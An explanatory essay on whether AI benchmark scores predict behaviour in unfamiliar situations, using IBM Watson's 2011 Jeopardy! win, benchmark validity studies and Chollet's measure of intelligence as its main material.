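# Whether AI systems handle the unexpected: what quiz games, changed rules and new games can test

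## What counts as unexpected for an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that carry out tasks such as answering questions, playing games or writing software. Researchers compare them mostly using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems or a collection of old exam questions. A high score shows that a system can do those tasks. People who build, buy or regulate AI usually also want to know how the system will behave in situations that the benchmark did not contain.

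The best-known case is Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. According to TribLive's *Watson has serious limitations*, the machine "excels on a limited playing field", in a game with clear, rigid rules. The article adds that chess will always have the same pieces and the same 64 squares, whereas people write *Jeopardy!* for other people and can easily adapt it. How well a winning system copes with an adapted game depends a good deal on how it acquired its skill and on the kind of change.

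### How AI systems come by their skills

Early chess and checkers programs followed explicit rules written by their programmers, according to Luo, Li and colleagues in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Watson came later and combined hand engineering with learning. David Ferrucci, who led the project, explains in Aventine's podcast episode *And the winner is…Watson!* that groups of researchers wrote separate components to propose possible answers or look for evidence. Machine learning (adjusting a program using data instead of by hand) then set how much weight each component had. The team kept testing the result against a database of past games. In Discover's *A Supercomputer Wins Jeopardy*, Ferrucci describes the aim as "to simply solve a task".

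Reinforcement learning replaces much of the work done by hand with trial and error. The program tries an action, and the game may return a reward, such as a point or a win. The training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make actions that led to reward more likely, and the process repeats. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two programs for board games, combined this with a search through possible moves and with self-play, in which the program plays against itself. Such training can take millions or billions of steps. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) attribute the strength of programs trained this way mostly to long optimisation inside a fixed environment.

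A general learning method is different from a general skill, though the two are easily confused. DreamerV3, one of the systems that Luo and colleagues discuss, used the same training configuration on more than 150 tasks but learned a separate way of acting for each, so its success did not require skill from one task to carry over to another. For this reason, Luo and colleagues treat strong play in one game and transfer to another as separate achievements that each need their own evidence.

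A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training it receives a stretch of text without the continuation and assigns a probability to each possible next word (or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another, according to how far off the prediction was. A model can better continue a half-finished sentence about cell division if its weights encode something about cells, so over billions or trillions of examples the weights come to encode many facts and patterns. Toppo explains in *A Cautionary AI tale* (2024) that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, produces its replies by predicting the most likely next word in the conversation.

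Developers rarely stop there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes a later stage, post-training, in which developers train the model further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning. Some of the rewards come from people who rate the answers, and others from automatic checks, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. A current language model therefore learns partly from rewards, as AlphaZero did, but from much broader material than a board game, since it has met text on nearly everything that people write about.

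### Benchmarks and what surrounds them

A quiz clue can illustrate the terms used in testing. For $600, *Jeopardy!* contestants once had to name the liquid that cushions a cell's nucleus and that splits in cytokinesis, as the nucleus splits in mitosis. The answer is cytoplasm.

The format of a test is the form in which the player receives tasks and the scorer accepts answers. On *Jeopardy!*, that means a short written clue, one correct response of a few words, a buzzer and a sum of money. A format can make the task easier, as when a player can tell from the words "this liquid" in a clue what kind of answer to look for. A designer who knows the format in advance can build a machine that lists candidates and discards whatever is not a liquid. That machine would be little help to someone who wanted to know why cells divide.

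The clues come from a task distribution, which is the range of tasks in a test and how often each occurs. This one includes occasional clues about cells but no instructions to comfort a frightened patient. A system's average score on a sample of clues estimates its average over that distribution. It is evidence about a different distribution only if there is reason to think the two are alike. Distributions can also change without announcement. Ferrucci remarks in the podcast that the show keeps evolving because its writers and their language change with the times, so "the same game" is only roughly the same from one decade to the next.

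Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. For example, the cytoplasm clue and its answer appear a few lines apart in the episode transcript that Aventine published on the web. A language model trained on that page might answer correctly from memory, and nobody could tell from the answer alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers do not currently track or disclose contamination, so outsiders can only guess how much of a score comes from recall.

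A model's score also depends on the harness, the software around the model during a test, which controls what the model sees, what it remembers and what it may do. Developers also call this software scaffolding, especially when it lets a model use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. One tester might give a model only the clue and accept its first reply, while another might add the category title, a web search and a second attempt. Both would report a score for "the model", though each would have measured a model together with a harness.

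### Three kinds of unexpected case

Whether something is unexpected depends on whose expectations are meant. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran a programme on the subject and counted a situation as novel if it violated an assumption in the player's picture of its surroundings, whether or not anyone had ever stated that assumption. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, call this definition good but very broad. Under it, the same change can be novel to one player and not to another. *NovelGym* (2024), a paper on a software platform for such tests, gives the example of a room whose layout is flipped. A robot that navigates by an assumed floor plan meets something new, while one that measures distances with a laser may detect no difference. Here, novelty means how far a task differs from what the system and the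 people who built it prepared for. The definition includes the builders because even a program that never learned anything can contain its programmer's foresight.

The mildest case is a new item under the old format and rules. For example, the next clue on a quiz board might call for the part of the cell that supplies most of its chemical energy (the mitochondrion). The contestant has never seen this clue but knows what to do with it. Most machine learning tests work this way. Developers hold some examples back from training and use them for the test, and Kejriwal and Thomas note that researchers originally understood those examples to come from the same distribution as the training data. Difficulty is separate from novelty, so even an extremely hard clue belongs to this case if the format and rules stay the same.

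The next kind of unexpected event is a stated change to a familiar task. Suppose the host announces that the right response is now the larger thing to which the old answer belongs, so "cytoplasm" loses 600 dollars and "cell" wins 600. The contestant needs the same biology as before, but must also understand the announcement and hold back a practised habit. The change may also affect only the format. For example, the host might accept only a three-sentence explanation, or put the clue in the middle of a long conversation. Both kinds of change involve stated rules, meaning rules that someone tells the player before play begins.

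People meet changed rules when they play a familiar game at someone else's house. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) uses such "house rules" as its everyday example. It also points out that reinforcement learning often fits a program's behaviour closely to the mechanics of one environment, which is a reason to expect trouble when the rules change. How much a change matters is hard to judge from how it looks. Kejriwal and Thomas illustrate this with the board game Monopoly, in which a player must own every property of a colour before building on any of them. If Boardwalk, one of the two blue properties, is painted lime green, its owner can build on it at once because it is now the only property of its colour, but the game plays exactly as before if both blue properties are painted lime green.

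The third case is an unfamiliar task with hidden rules, which the player must work out by acting and watching what happens. The words of the clue could, for example, appear as coloured tiles on a screen, with four unmarked keys underneath. Pressing a key shifts some of the tiles. Nothing indicates whether the aim is to answer a question, sort the tiles by colour or clear the screen, and knowing the word "cytoplasm" may not help. The player has to press a key, guess what it did, and choose the next key partly to test that guess. Ying and colleagues use the term "novel games" only for environments in which the rules, the properties of objects or the goals are unknown at first or change during play. They explicitly exclude unseen instances of a familiar game and variations in its settings.

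Real cases do not always fit one of these categories. The host could introduce the new scoring rule without announcing it, so that a contestant says "cytoplasm", loses 600 dollars and has to work out why. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) studies changes like this in a small grid world, where a yellow key used to open the door and now only a blue one does. The program can discover the change only by encountering it. Because the task is familiar but the new rule is hidden, this case falls between a stated change and a wholly unfamiliar game. In such experiments, it matters which part was new to the player and which part the player had been told.

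### The claim and the view against it

An AI system's success in a fixed format shows that it was prepared for that format, but not how it will handle a stated change in the rules or a task with hidden rules. Critics of famous AI victories sometimes write as though a machine that wins at one thing must fail at the next, but a win proves neither failure nor success elsewhere. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, argues in Aventine's *How IBM’s Big Bet Failed* that Watson was a great system for *Jeopardy!* but that this gave no reason to expect the same technology to solve cancer.

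The reasoning behind the claim also applies to systems other than Watson. Two contestants could have identical scores even though one knows some biology and follows instructions well, while the other matches the wording of each clue against a library and returns the best-supported phrase of the right type. Both would reply "cytoplasm" at first. Once the host announced the new rule, the first would switch to "cell" and the second would carry on as before, but nobody could have predicted this from their original scores. A real program could plausibly work like the second contestant, because a team that tunes a program against past games will keep whatever raises its score on them and has no reason to discard a shortcut that works only there.

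The opposing view rests on how much broader the training of AI systems has become since 2011. Watson's builders prepared it for one quiz show. The developers of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) train it on text from across the internet, including rulebooks, instructions, puzzles and arguments over house rules, and then on many further tasks. If such a model does well on a quiz that nobody tuned it for, the result is some evidence of a general skill, much as a small opinion poll is evidence of what a whole population thinks. On this view, a stated rule change is one more instruction in plain language, and the model has seen a great many of those. Broad training might even help a model cope with hidden rules. Ying and colleagues think that rapid adaptation depends on building an internal model of the new environment, but they concede that a very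 large system might get surprisingly far by generalising from diverse training data. They call how far an open empirical question.

Both views can accept the story of the two contestants. They disagree about which contestant a broadly trained model resembles, and about whether a benchmark is a fair sample of what the model can do. Contamination or tuning towards a particular benchmark makes the sample unfair, just as a poll is unfair if the pollster picks respondents for their answers. A small sample is also more reliable when ability is fairly even across tasks, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the abilities of general-purpose systems as "jagged", varying widely from one task or context to another. A critic who wants to call every success mere preparation, however, needs to say what evidence would count against that, because otherwise the claim can't be tested.

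Several kinds of evidence bear on the dispute. Watson is a well-documented case of engineers preparing a machine for one format and winning in it. Theorists have asked what any score can establish, using construct validity (the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure) and François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Experimenters have taken tasks that models already do well, changed the wording, format or rules, and compared the scores. In general game playing, programs receive the rules only when the match begins, so programmers cannot prepare for that particular game. Other games come with no instructions, so people and machines must learn them by playing. Comparing one model in several harnesses (the software around it) helps to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. Hospitals, schools and companies also use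 AI systems in situations that no test designer chose.

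## IBM Watson on Jeopardy!: a win in a fixed format

### The match

Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful players in the history of *Jeopardy!*, at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, before an audience of company executives and clients. According to Paramount Press Express' *Watson Wins 'Jeopardy!' The IBM Challenge* (2011), Jennings held the record for consecutive wins (74 games) and Rutter had earned more money on the show than anyone else. Ferrucci (2013) dates the deciding session to January 14, 2011. The match aired a month later, in three episodes that ended on February 16.

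The combined total from two games decided the winner of the match. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* and Markoff's New York Times report, *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’* (2011), both give the totals below. The scores for the second game come from The Christian Science Monitor's *Watson on Jeopardy*.

| | Watson | Jennings | Rutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | $35,734 | $4,800 | $10,400 |
| Second game | $41,413 | $19,200 | $11,200 |
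| Total | $77,147 | $24,000 | $21,600 |

Each of the two main rounds has a board of 30 clues in six categories. The host reads a clue aloud, and when he finishes, the players may press a buzzer. The first to press answers, and gains the clue's dollar value if right or loses it if wrong. A few clues are hidden Daily Doubles, which only the player who picked the clue may answer, after choosing how much to bet. The game ends with Final Jeopardy, a single clue that players bet on before seeing it.

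IBM and the show's producers agreed beforehand to exclude clues that relied on a picture, sound or video, and clues that needed a spoken explanation from the host (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010, *Building Watson*). In one category of the second kind, the host told players that each clue would be a word made of two postal abbreviations and that they had to name the states, so "Vain" called for Virginia and Indiana. An announcement like this is a small stated rule change, so the contest left out one of the main kinds of unexpected case. Watson also had no web access during play.

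Some puzzles remained. In the category Rhyme Time, for example, the place where Pelé stores his ball is a "soccer locker", and contestants know without being told that the answer must rhyme. In rarer categories, players have to work out the pattern as the answers are revealed. The match therefore contained some hidden rules, but each applied only within a single category of five clues.

The buzzer caused more argument than the clues. Human players wait for a light, and pressing too early locks them out for about a quarter of a second. Markoff reports that Jennings and Rutter were good at anticipating the light and could sometimes press with almost no delay. Watson received an electronic signal instead, and when its confidence was high it could press within about 10 milliseconds. In one round it buzzed first on 24 of the 30 clues. *Computer creams human 'Jeopardy!' champs* (Oberman, 2011)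 attributes the win to Watson beating its opponents to the buzzer "again and again". IBM's researchers acknowledged that the buzzer had helped, while both champions said it was not necessarily an unfair advantage.

The buzzer makes the final score hard to interpret. When all three players know the answer, the fastest one wins the money, so Watson's $77,147 to Jennings's $24,000 reflects reaction time as well as knowledge. Luck also mattered. The researchers conceded that if Jennings had found one more Daily Double, the match might have stayed open until the last clue. Before the match, Ferrucci and colleagues had warned that a few games would not be a statistically meaningful test of how well Watson answered questions, and they used thousands of old clues to measure that instead.

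### How Watson answered a clue

DeepQA, the software behind Watson, produced many possible answers to a clue and then looked for evidence for each. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate part of the process with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", whose answer is Nixon.

Before Watson played, IBM's team studied a sample of 20,000 clues to see what kinds of things contestants are asked about, then assembled a library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works to match. A program extended the library with related passages from the web. During a game, Watson could consult only what was already stored.

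When a clue arrived, the software parsed the sentence and looked for its focus, the part that the answer can replace. In "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", the focus is "He", and replacing it with "Nixon" produces a statement to check. The software also looked for a word that gives the type of answer, such as "maneuver" in a chess clue. This step relied on the show's conventions, since its clues are statements with a gap in them and its puzzle categories recur year after year. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) describes a clue about the novel *Ivanhoe* that contained both "his" and "her", so the software could not determine which word stood for the answer. The team did not fix the problem because they found that such clues were very rare and that a fix would have little use outside the show.

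Watson then searched its library in several ways and extracted several hundred candidate answers. If an encyclopedia article looked relevant, for instance, its title became a candidate. Titles could serve as answers because the show accepts a name or a short phrase. For about 85 percent of clues, the correct answer was among the top 250 candidates. If the search missed the correct answer, no later step could recover it.

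A quick filter cut the list to roughly 100 candidates, and the software searched again for passages containing both a candidate and the words of the clue. One passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring programs then rated the evidence. One counted the words shared by the clue and the passage, and another measured the longest similar stretches of text. Both gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score, because both names are in the sentence. A scorer that compared grammatical structure separated them, since the answer had to be the person who was pardoned. Others checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, they could rule out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, but not Cervantes. Scoring the evidence depended less on the show than any other step did, because grammar and dates work the same way outside a quiz.

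The software next merged different names for the same thing (such as Abraham Lincoln and Honest Abe) and combined the scores into one estimate of how likely each answer was to be right. Watson learned how much weight to give each score by comparing its candidate answers with the known answers to past clues, more than 14,000 of them in a full training run. Separate models handled puzzles and other special types of clue. The final ranking therefore reflected which kinds of evidence had tended to point to right answers on *Jeopardy!*.

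A good estimate of confidence helps a lot in a game that penalizes wrong answers. Suppose a system can answer 40 percent of all clues correctly. If it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it will be right on 40 percent of the clues it attempts, however few it attempts. If it ranks its answers perfectly and attempts only the half it is most confident in, it will be right on 80 percent of those.

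Watson pressed the buzzer if its confidence passed a threshold, and near the end of a game the threshold depended on the scores. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues explain why in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014). A player can at most double their money in Final Jeopardy. If the leader has $20,000, a player with $9,900 can reach only $19,800, so that player should press on the last clue before Final Jeopardy even with a poor guess. A player with $10,100 could reach $20,200 and may do best never to press on that clue.

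To work out such decisions, the IBM team built a simulator from data on thousands of past episodes. It modelled how often contestants buzz, how often they are right, how much they bet and where the Daily Doubles tend to be. Watson learned its strategy for betting on Daily Doubles through reinforcement learning over millions of simulated games. The simulator contained no clues, because the team saw little prospect of generating realistic ones and treated right and wrong answers as chance events. This part of Watson was specific to *Jeopardy!* and did not involve language.

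### Accuracy on the show's clues and on other questions

IBM already had a question-answering system, called PIQUANT, which a team of four had developed over six years. The researchers spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!* and tried it on 500 clues. It got 13 percent right overall, and only 47 percent on the few clues where its confidence was highest. By the end of 2008, DeepQA attempted 70 percent of the clues and got about 70 percent of those right, though a single processor needed two hours for each clue. By 2010 it got about 85 percent right at the same rate of attempts, and 2,500 processor cores working in parallel had cut the time to a few seconds. Brown and colleagues report that when the full system had to answer every clue, it got 71.1 percent right on 3,508 clues it had not seen before. Without the evidence scorers, it got 50.0 percent.

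Human winners of past games answered 40 to 50 percent of the clues on average, with 85 to 95 percent of their answers correct. In his long winning run, Jennings answered 62 percent and got 92 percent of those right. The comparison is rough, because the humans could answer only when they buzzed in first, while Watson in these tests could choose from all the clues. Still, it suggests that Watson in 2010 answered questions roughly as well as a champion, and that speed and luck contributed a good deal to its large margin in the match.

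All of these tests used new clues in the old format. Ferrucci and colleagues also tried DeepQA on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations for search and question-answering systems. TREC questions were much simpler in form than *Jeopardy!* clues. The table gives the share of questions each system answered correctly.

| System | *Jeopardy!* clues | TREC questions |
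|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT (2005) and OpenEphyra (2007), built for TREC | under 15% | under 50% |
| DeepQA in 2008, not adapted to TREC | over 50% | about 35% |
| DeepQA in 2008, adapted | – | over 60% |
| DeepQA in 2010, not adapted to TREC | slightly above 67% | 51% |
| DeepQA in 2010, adapted | – | 67% |

Each system did worse on questions its builders had not prepared it for, even when those questions were easier to read. The two older systems lost the most, while DeepQA kept much of its performance. Without adaptation, its 2010 version did at least as well on TREC questions as the earlier systems built for them, although IBM's account doesn't make clear whether all the systems faced the same questions.

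In 2008, adapting the system to TREC questions took a few weeks. Engineers plugged in components that specialists had already tuned to TREC, then retrained the final ranking on TREC questions. This was a success for the design, but people did the adapting, using a supply of questions with known answers. Ferrucci and Brown (2012), in *AdaptWatson*, describe a similar procedure for every new field and say that without enough data it would be very hard, if not impossible, to develop general methods. They also expected to need new techniques for each field, at a time when IBM was preparing versions of Watson for doctors. By contrast, a contestant who hears a new rule from the host has to adapt in seconds, with no practice clues.

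### The Toronto error

Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game. It had $36,681 to Rutter's $5,400 and Jennings's $2,400, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy*. The Final Jeopardy clue, in the category "U.S. Cities", asked for the city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a World War II battle. Both humans correctly answered Chicago, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?????"

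Ferrucci gave several explanations afterwards. eWeek's *IBM's Watson Wins in Jeopardy, Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* reports from his blog that category names on the show "only weakly suggest" the expected answer, so Watson gave them little weight. He told Markoff that in the data a category about US cities can have answers that are countries, European cities or mayors. If the clue itself had contained the words "U.S. city", the software would have favoured American cities more strongly. There are also places called Toronto in the United States, and TIME's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on ‘Jeopardy!’?* adds that the Canadian one has a baseball team in the American League. The clue was also awkward because its second half leaves out the word "airport", which readers have to supply from the first half. Chicago was second on Watson's list, according to CIO Insight's *IBM’s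 Watson Wins Jeopardy Match, Despite U.S. Geography Stumble*.

Giving categories little weight was probably sensible on average. Brown and colleagues say that, with few exceptions, the team counted a new component as a success only if it raised the accuracy of the whole system, and a strict reading of category names would have lost correct answers elsewhere. "U.S. Cities" was meant literally, and a person can usually see that from the title and the clue together. Watson had learned how much to rely on categories in general but was poor at recognizing when a category should decide the answer. The clue was ordinary for the show, so the mistake is not evidence about how Watson would have handled changed rules.

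Players bet before they see the Final Jeopardy clue, so Watson's small bet of $947 could reflect only the category and the state of the game. Discover's *Jeopardy, Day 2* misread it as a sign that the machine knew it was unsure of its answer. The five question marks did indicate low confidence in the answer. On an ordinary clue, Watson could have chosen not to buzz in, but Final Jeopardy forced it to respond.

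### Could the writers have beaten Watson?

Four days after the last episode, the journalist Stephen Baker argued in TribLive that the show's writers could stop machines like Watson by changing the clues. Baker had followed the project for a year and was about to publish a book on it. He suggested fewer clues about plain facts, such as which biblical figure lived in a whale, and more that depend on judgment, innuendo and human experience. His example was "Look in this direction and you'll see the wainscoting." Wainscoting is panelling on the lower part of a wall, so the answer is "down". Baker reports that Watson struggled badly with this clue.

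He argues that Watson depended on a fixed format, understood nothing, and lacked the experience of having a body. Any of these three claims could be true without the others.

IBM's own results support the claim about format. DeepQA lost accuracy when it moved to TREC questions, and the match left out clues with spoken instructions. But *Jeopardy!*, though much narrower than human language, was far more varied than chess. In their 20,000 clues, Ferrucci and colleagues found 2,500 different words for the type of answer, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. Looking up the answer in a database worked for fewer than 2 percent, so the team needed methods that would work on clues nobody had seen. Ferrucci and colleagues wrote that their challenge would not settle question answering in the way that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, may have settled chess.

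Baker's proposal would also leave the format unchanged. The wainscoting clue is a single sentence that names the type of answer ("this direction") and takes a one-word reply. The proposal would change the task distribution by adding more clues of a kind that used to be rare. Watson's accuracy would very likely have dropped at first. The engineers could then have collected the new clues and retrained on them, as they did for TREC, so the writers' advantage might have lasted only a season or two. It is hard to say how much of the lost accuracy retraining would have recovered. By 2010, progress on the existing clues was already slowing, because the remaining problems were either very difficult or affected only a few clues.

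The claim that Watson understood nothing is harder to test, because no quiz score could settle whether words meant anything to a machine. Baker writes that Watson "knows nothing" and grasped the word "Othello" no better than a parrot would. The claim still suggests that Watson should fail when an answer depends on something too obvious for anyone to write down, and it sometimes did. One clue asked for the anatomical oddity of the gymnast George Eyser. Watson said "leg", but the answer was that he was missing one. In *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2*, Lieberman (2011), an AI researcher at MIT, reports Ferrucci's explanation that "oddity" was the difficult word, because recognising something as odd requires knowing what is normal. Lieberman adds that Watson could not tell whether a sentence was in its library because it was simply true or because someone found it remarkable. The New Atlantis lists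 further errors, including missed puns and a repetition of Jennings's wrong response, and concludes that Watson did not process language in a very sophisticated way.

The parrot comparison goes too far, however, because Watson handled some relations between words well, though it handled others badly. Matching words alone could not have distinguished Ford from Nixon, but one of Watson's components could. When asked which country shares Chile's longest land border, Watson favored Argentina over Bolivia on geographical evidence, even though a border dispute had made Bolivia more prominent in the news.

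Ferrucci did not claim that Watson thought as people do. IBM quotes him as saying that the goal was "not to model the human brain" but to build a computer that is more effective at understanding and interacting in natural language. After the Toronto answer, he told Markoff, "We failed to deeply understand what was going on there." His model was the computer in *Star Trek*, which takes follow-up questions and asks questions in return. The match did not test this kind of conversation. *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, by Murdock and Tesauro, two members of his team, calls human-level conversation an "elusive and daunting" goal.

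Baker's claim that only a contestant with a body is likely to answer "down" is the weakest of the three. Watson's library included dictionaries, and a person who had never seen a panelled room could learn from a dictionary where wainscoting goes and get the answer. The clue does require a further step, from the lower part of a wall to the direction in which someone would look, and few texts are likely to spell that out. Watson might therefore have failed because it missed that step, not because it lacked a body. To find out which, a tester would need two sets of clues: some about bodily experiences that texts describe outright, and others that have nothing to do with the body but require the same kind of unstated step.

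## What a score can show in theory

Suppose a system answers 90 percent of questions correctly in the format in which its builders tested it, and 20 percent of the cases it meets in use fall outside that format. Nobody has measured its success rate on those cases, so call it *s*. The overall success rate is then:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × *s* = 0.72 + 0.2*s*

The test result is consistent with any overall success rate from 72 percent, if the system fails every case outside the format (*s* = 0), to 92 percent, if it handles all of them (*s* = 1).

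Anyone who says that this system will be right 90 percent of the time in use is assuming that *s* is also 0.9. A longer test would reduce the error due to chance but leave the 20-point range unchanged, because all the extra questions would come from the same format. With 500 questions, chance could easily put the measured score two or three points off the true one, and with 50,000 the error would shrink to about a quarter of a point. The score also doesn't settle which of two systems to prefer. A rival that scores 85 percent in the tested format would do better overall if its success rate on the other cases were more than 20 points higher than this system's.

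IBM measured something like *s* when it tried DeepQA on TREC questions without adapting it. The result is one value for one kind of unfamiliar question, and it helps little in predicting how Watson would have handled a new rule from the host. Without such a measurement, anyone who wants to narrow the range has to add an assumption, such as that the other cases resemble the tested ones in every way that matters, or that a single ability produces success in both. People usually have such an ability in mind when they say that a machine that wins quizzes understands language.

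### From winning quizzes to understanding language

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity (whether a test measures what it is meant to measure) for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models by separating the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from the task, the scoring and the claims people base on the results. Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is to give short answers, and an answer scores if it exactly matches the correct one. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity when people use the results to make claims about logical reasoning in general.

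The same analysis applies to Watson's win. The prize money depended on fast buzzing and good betting as well as correct answers, so accuracy is the better score to start from. But accuracy also depends on stored facts. A contestant can understand a clue and not know the answer, and a machine can sometimes find the answer without understanding the clue. Understanding language also includes much that no quiz clue requires, such as noticing that a speaker is joking or answering a follow-up question. The win is strong evidence that Watson could answer quiz clues, but it shows that Watson understands language only if answering such clues requires understanding them. We can reasonably assume that it does for a person, but whether it does for a machine is disputed.

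GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) was an influential attempt to solve this problem with a wider set of tasks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes how GLUE's creators informally surveyed colleagues, received 30 proposals and dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing. Eight or nine tasks remained, all in English, and most asked how two sentences relate. The tasks did not systematically cover the skills that understanding requires, and they neglected negation and how meaning depends on context. Raji and colleagues accept that a model with a high GLUE score can perform well across those tasks, but they deny that this amounts to general language understanding. Microsoft was less careful in January 2021, when it called its model's better-than-human score on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward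 general AI".

The title of their paper comes from a children's book in which Grover, a *Sesame Street* character, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He walks through rooms of oddly chosen objects until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a finite dataset can't represent a general ability any better than the museum represents the world, and that enlarging the dataset would not help. They recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. For broader questions, they suggest other methods, such as studying a system's errors or removing a component to see what changes, as IBM did when it ran Watson without its evidence scorers.

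Their argument relies too heavily on the word "finite". An opinion poll is finite too, but a thousand people can represent a country well if the pollster has defined the population and picked respondents at random. GLUE's greater problem is that nobody had defined the population of language tasks or sampled from it by any rule. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) do name a population for their own benchmark: all the games that people could design for other people to play. But their first 100 games are adapted from titles in the top charts of two online stores, which are a small part of that population.

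Few benchmarks use random sampling. Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Only 17.1 percent of these used random sampling even in part. To show what can go wrong, Bean and colleagues describe a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles large ones. The table gives the other main counts.

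| | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Use a contested definition (share of those that give one) | 47.8% |
| Offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

These figures measure how often researchers present evidence that a benchmark is valid, and a benchmark without such evidence may still be valid. The reviewers' judgements are also somewhat unreliable. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

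Researchers can also check validity from the scores themselves. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models in a similar order, and each should agree less closely with a benchmark that measures something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on "reasoning" benchmarks agreed with rankings on "knowledge" benchmarks about as closely as rankings on benchmarks with the same label agreed with each other. In a smaller set of tests on reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), a shared format for answering and scoring predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. The clearest divide separated tests in which a language model graded free-text answers from all the others.

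A benchmark's label can mislead readers about what it measures. BBQ, for example, is meant to detect social bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Rankings of models by accuracy on BBQ agreed more with their rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests.

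These results offer some support for the view that broad training produces broad skill. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single general ability may be raising scores across many benchmarks, and that their analysis did not separate it out. If such an ability exists, a model that leads on one test will probably also rank high on others. But the correlations are between rankings, which could stay the same even if every model lost 30 points on an unfamiliar format. Even a perfect correlation therefore would not determine the value of *s*.

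### Chollet's measure of intelligence

People often infer general ability from a particular skill, and this works fairly well when they are judging other people. A strong chess player must have learned the game, using abilities that would also help with other things. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that the inference fails for machines because their builders can produce skill in two ways that need no general ability.

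The first is to build in knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with the chess computer Deep Blue. The second is to supply enormous amounts of practice. Chollet's extreme case is a table that lists situations and the right action for each. In a new situation, the program takes the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game and still be useless at the next. A real example is OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play. It beat top human players at a version limited to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

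Chollet therefore wants to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skill. In simplified form, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)]

The average covers a chosen range of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope, and whoever uses the formula must decide how much each task counts. Skill is how well the system performs a task after training. Priors are the relevant information the system contains before training, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Chollet expresses priors and experience relative to the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task. A system that needs to see the same thing many times builds up more experience than one that learns it at once.

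Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and describes how far the test goes beyond the training. It is the share of the solution needed in the test that is missing from both the system's starting state and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. In Chollet's example, the training consists of two points on a line, one at −0.75 labelled "false" and one at 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero". This rule fails in the test, where a point at −0.1 has the correct label "true". A program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one is longer than the training requires, but it succeeds in the test because −0.1 is 0.25 away from the "true" point and 0.65 away from the "false" one.

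In an invented example, two systems reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.7, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2 and scores 0.9 × 0.7 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2.1. The second needs experience of 0.8 and scores 0.9 × 0.7 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.7. The two would tie on an ordinary benchmark, but the first scores three times as high on Chollet's measure.

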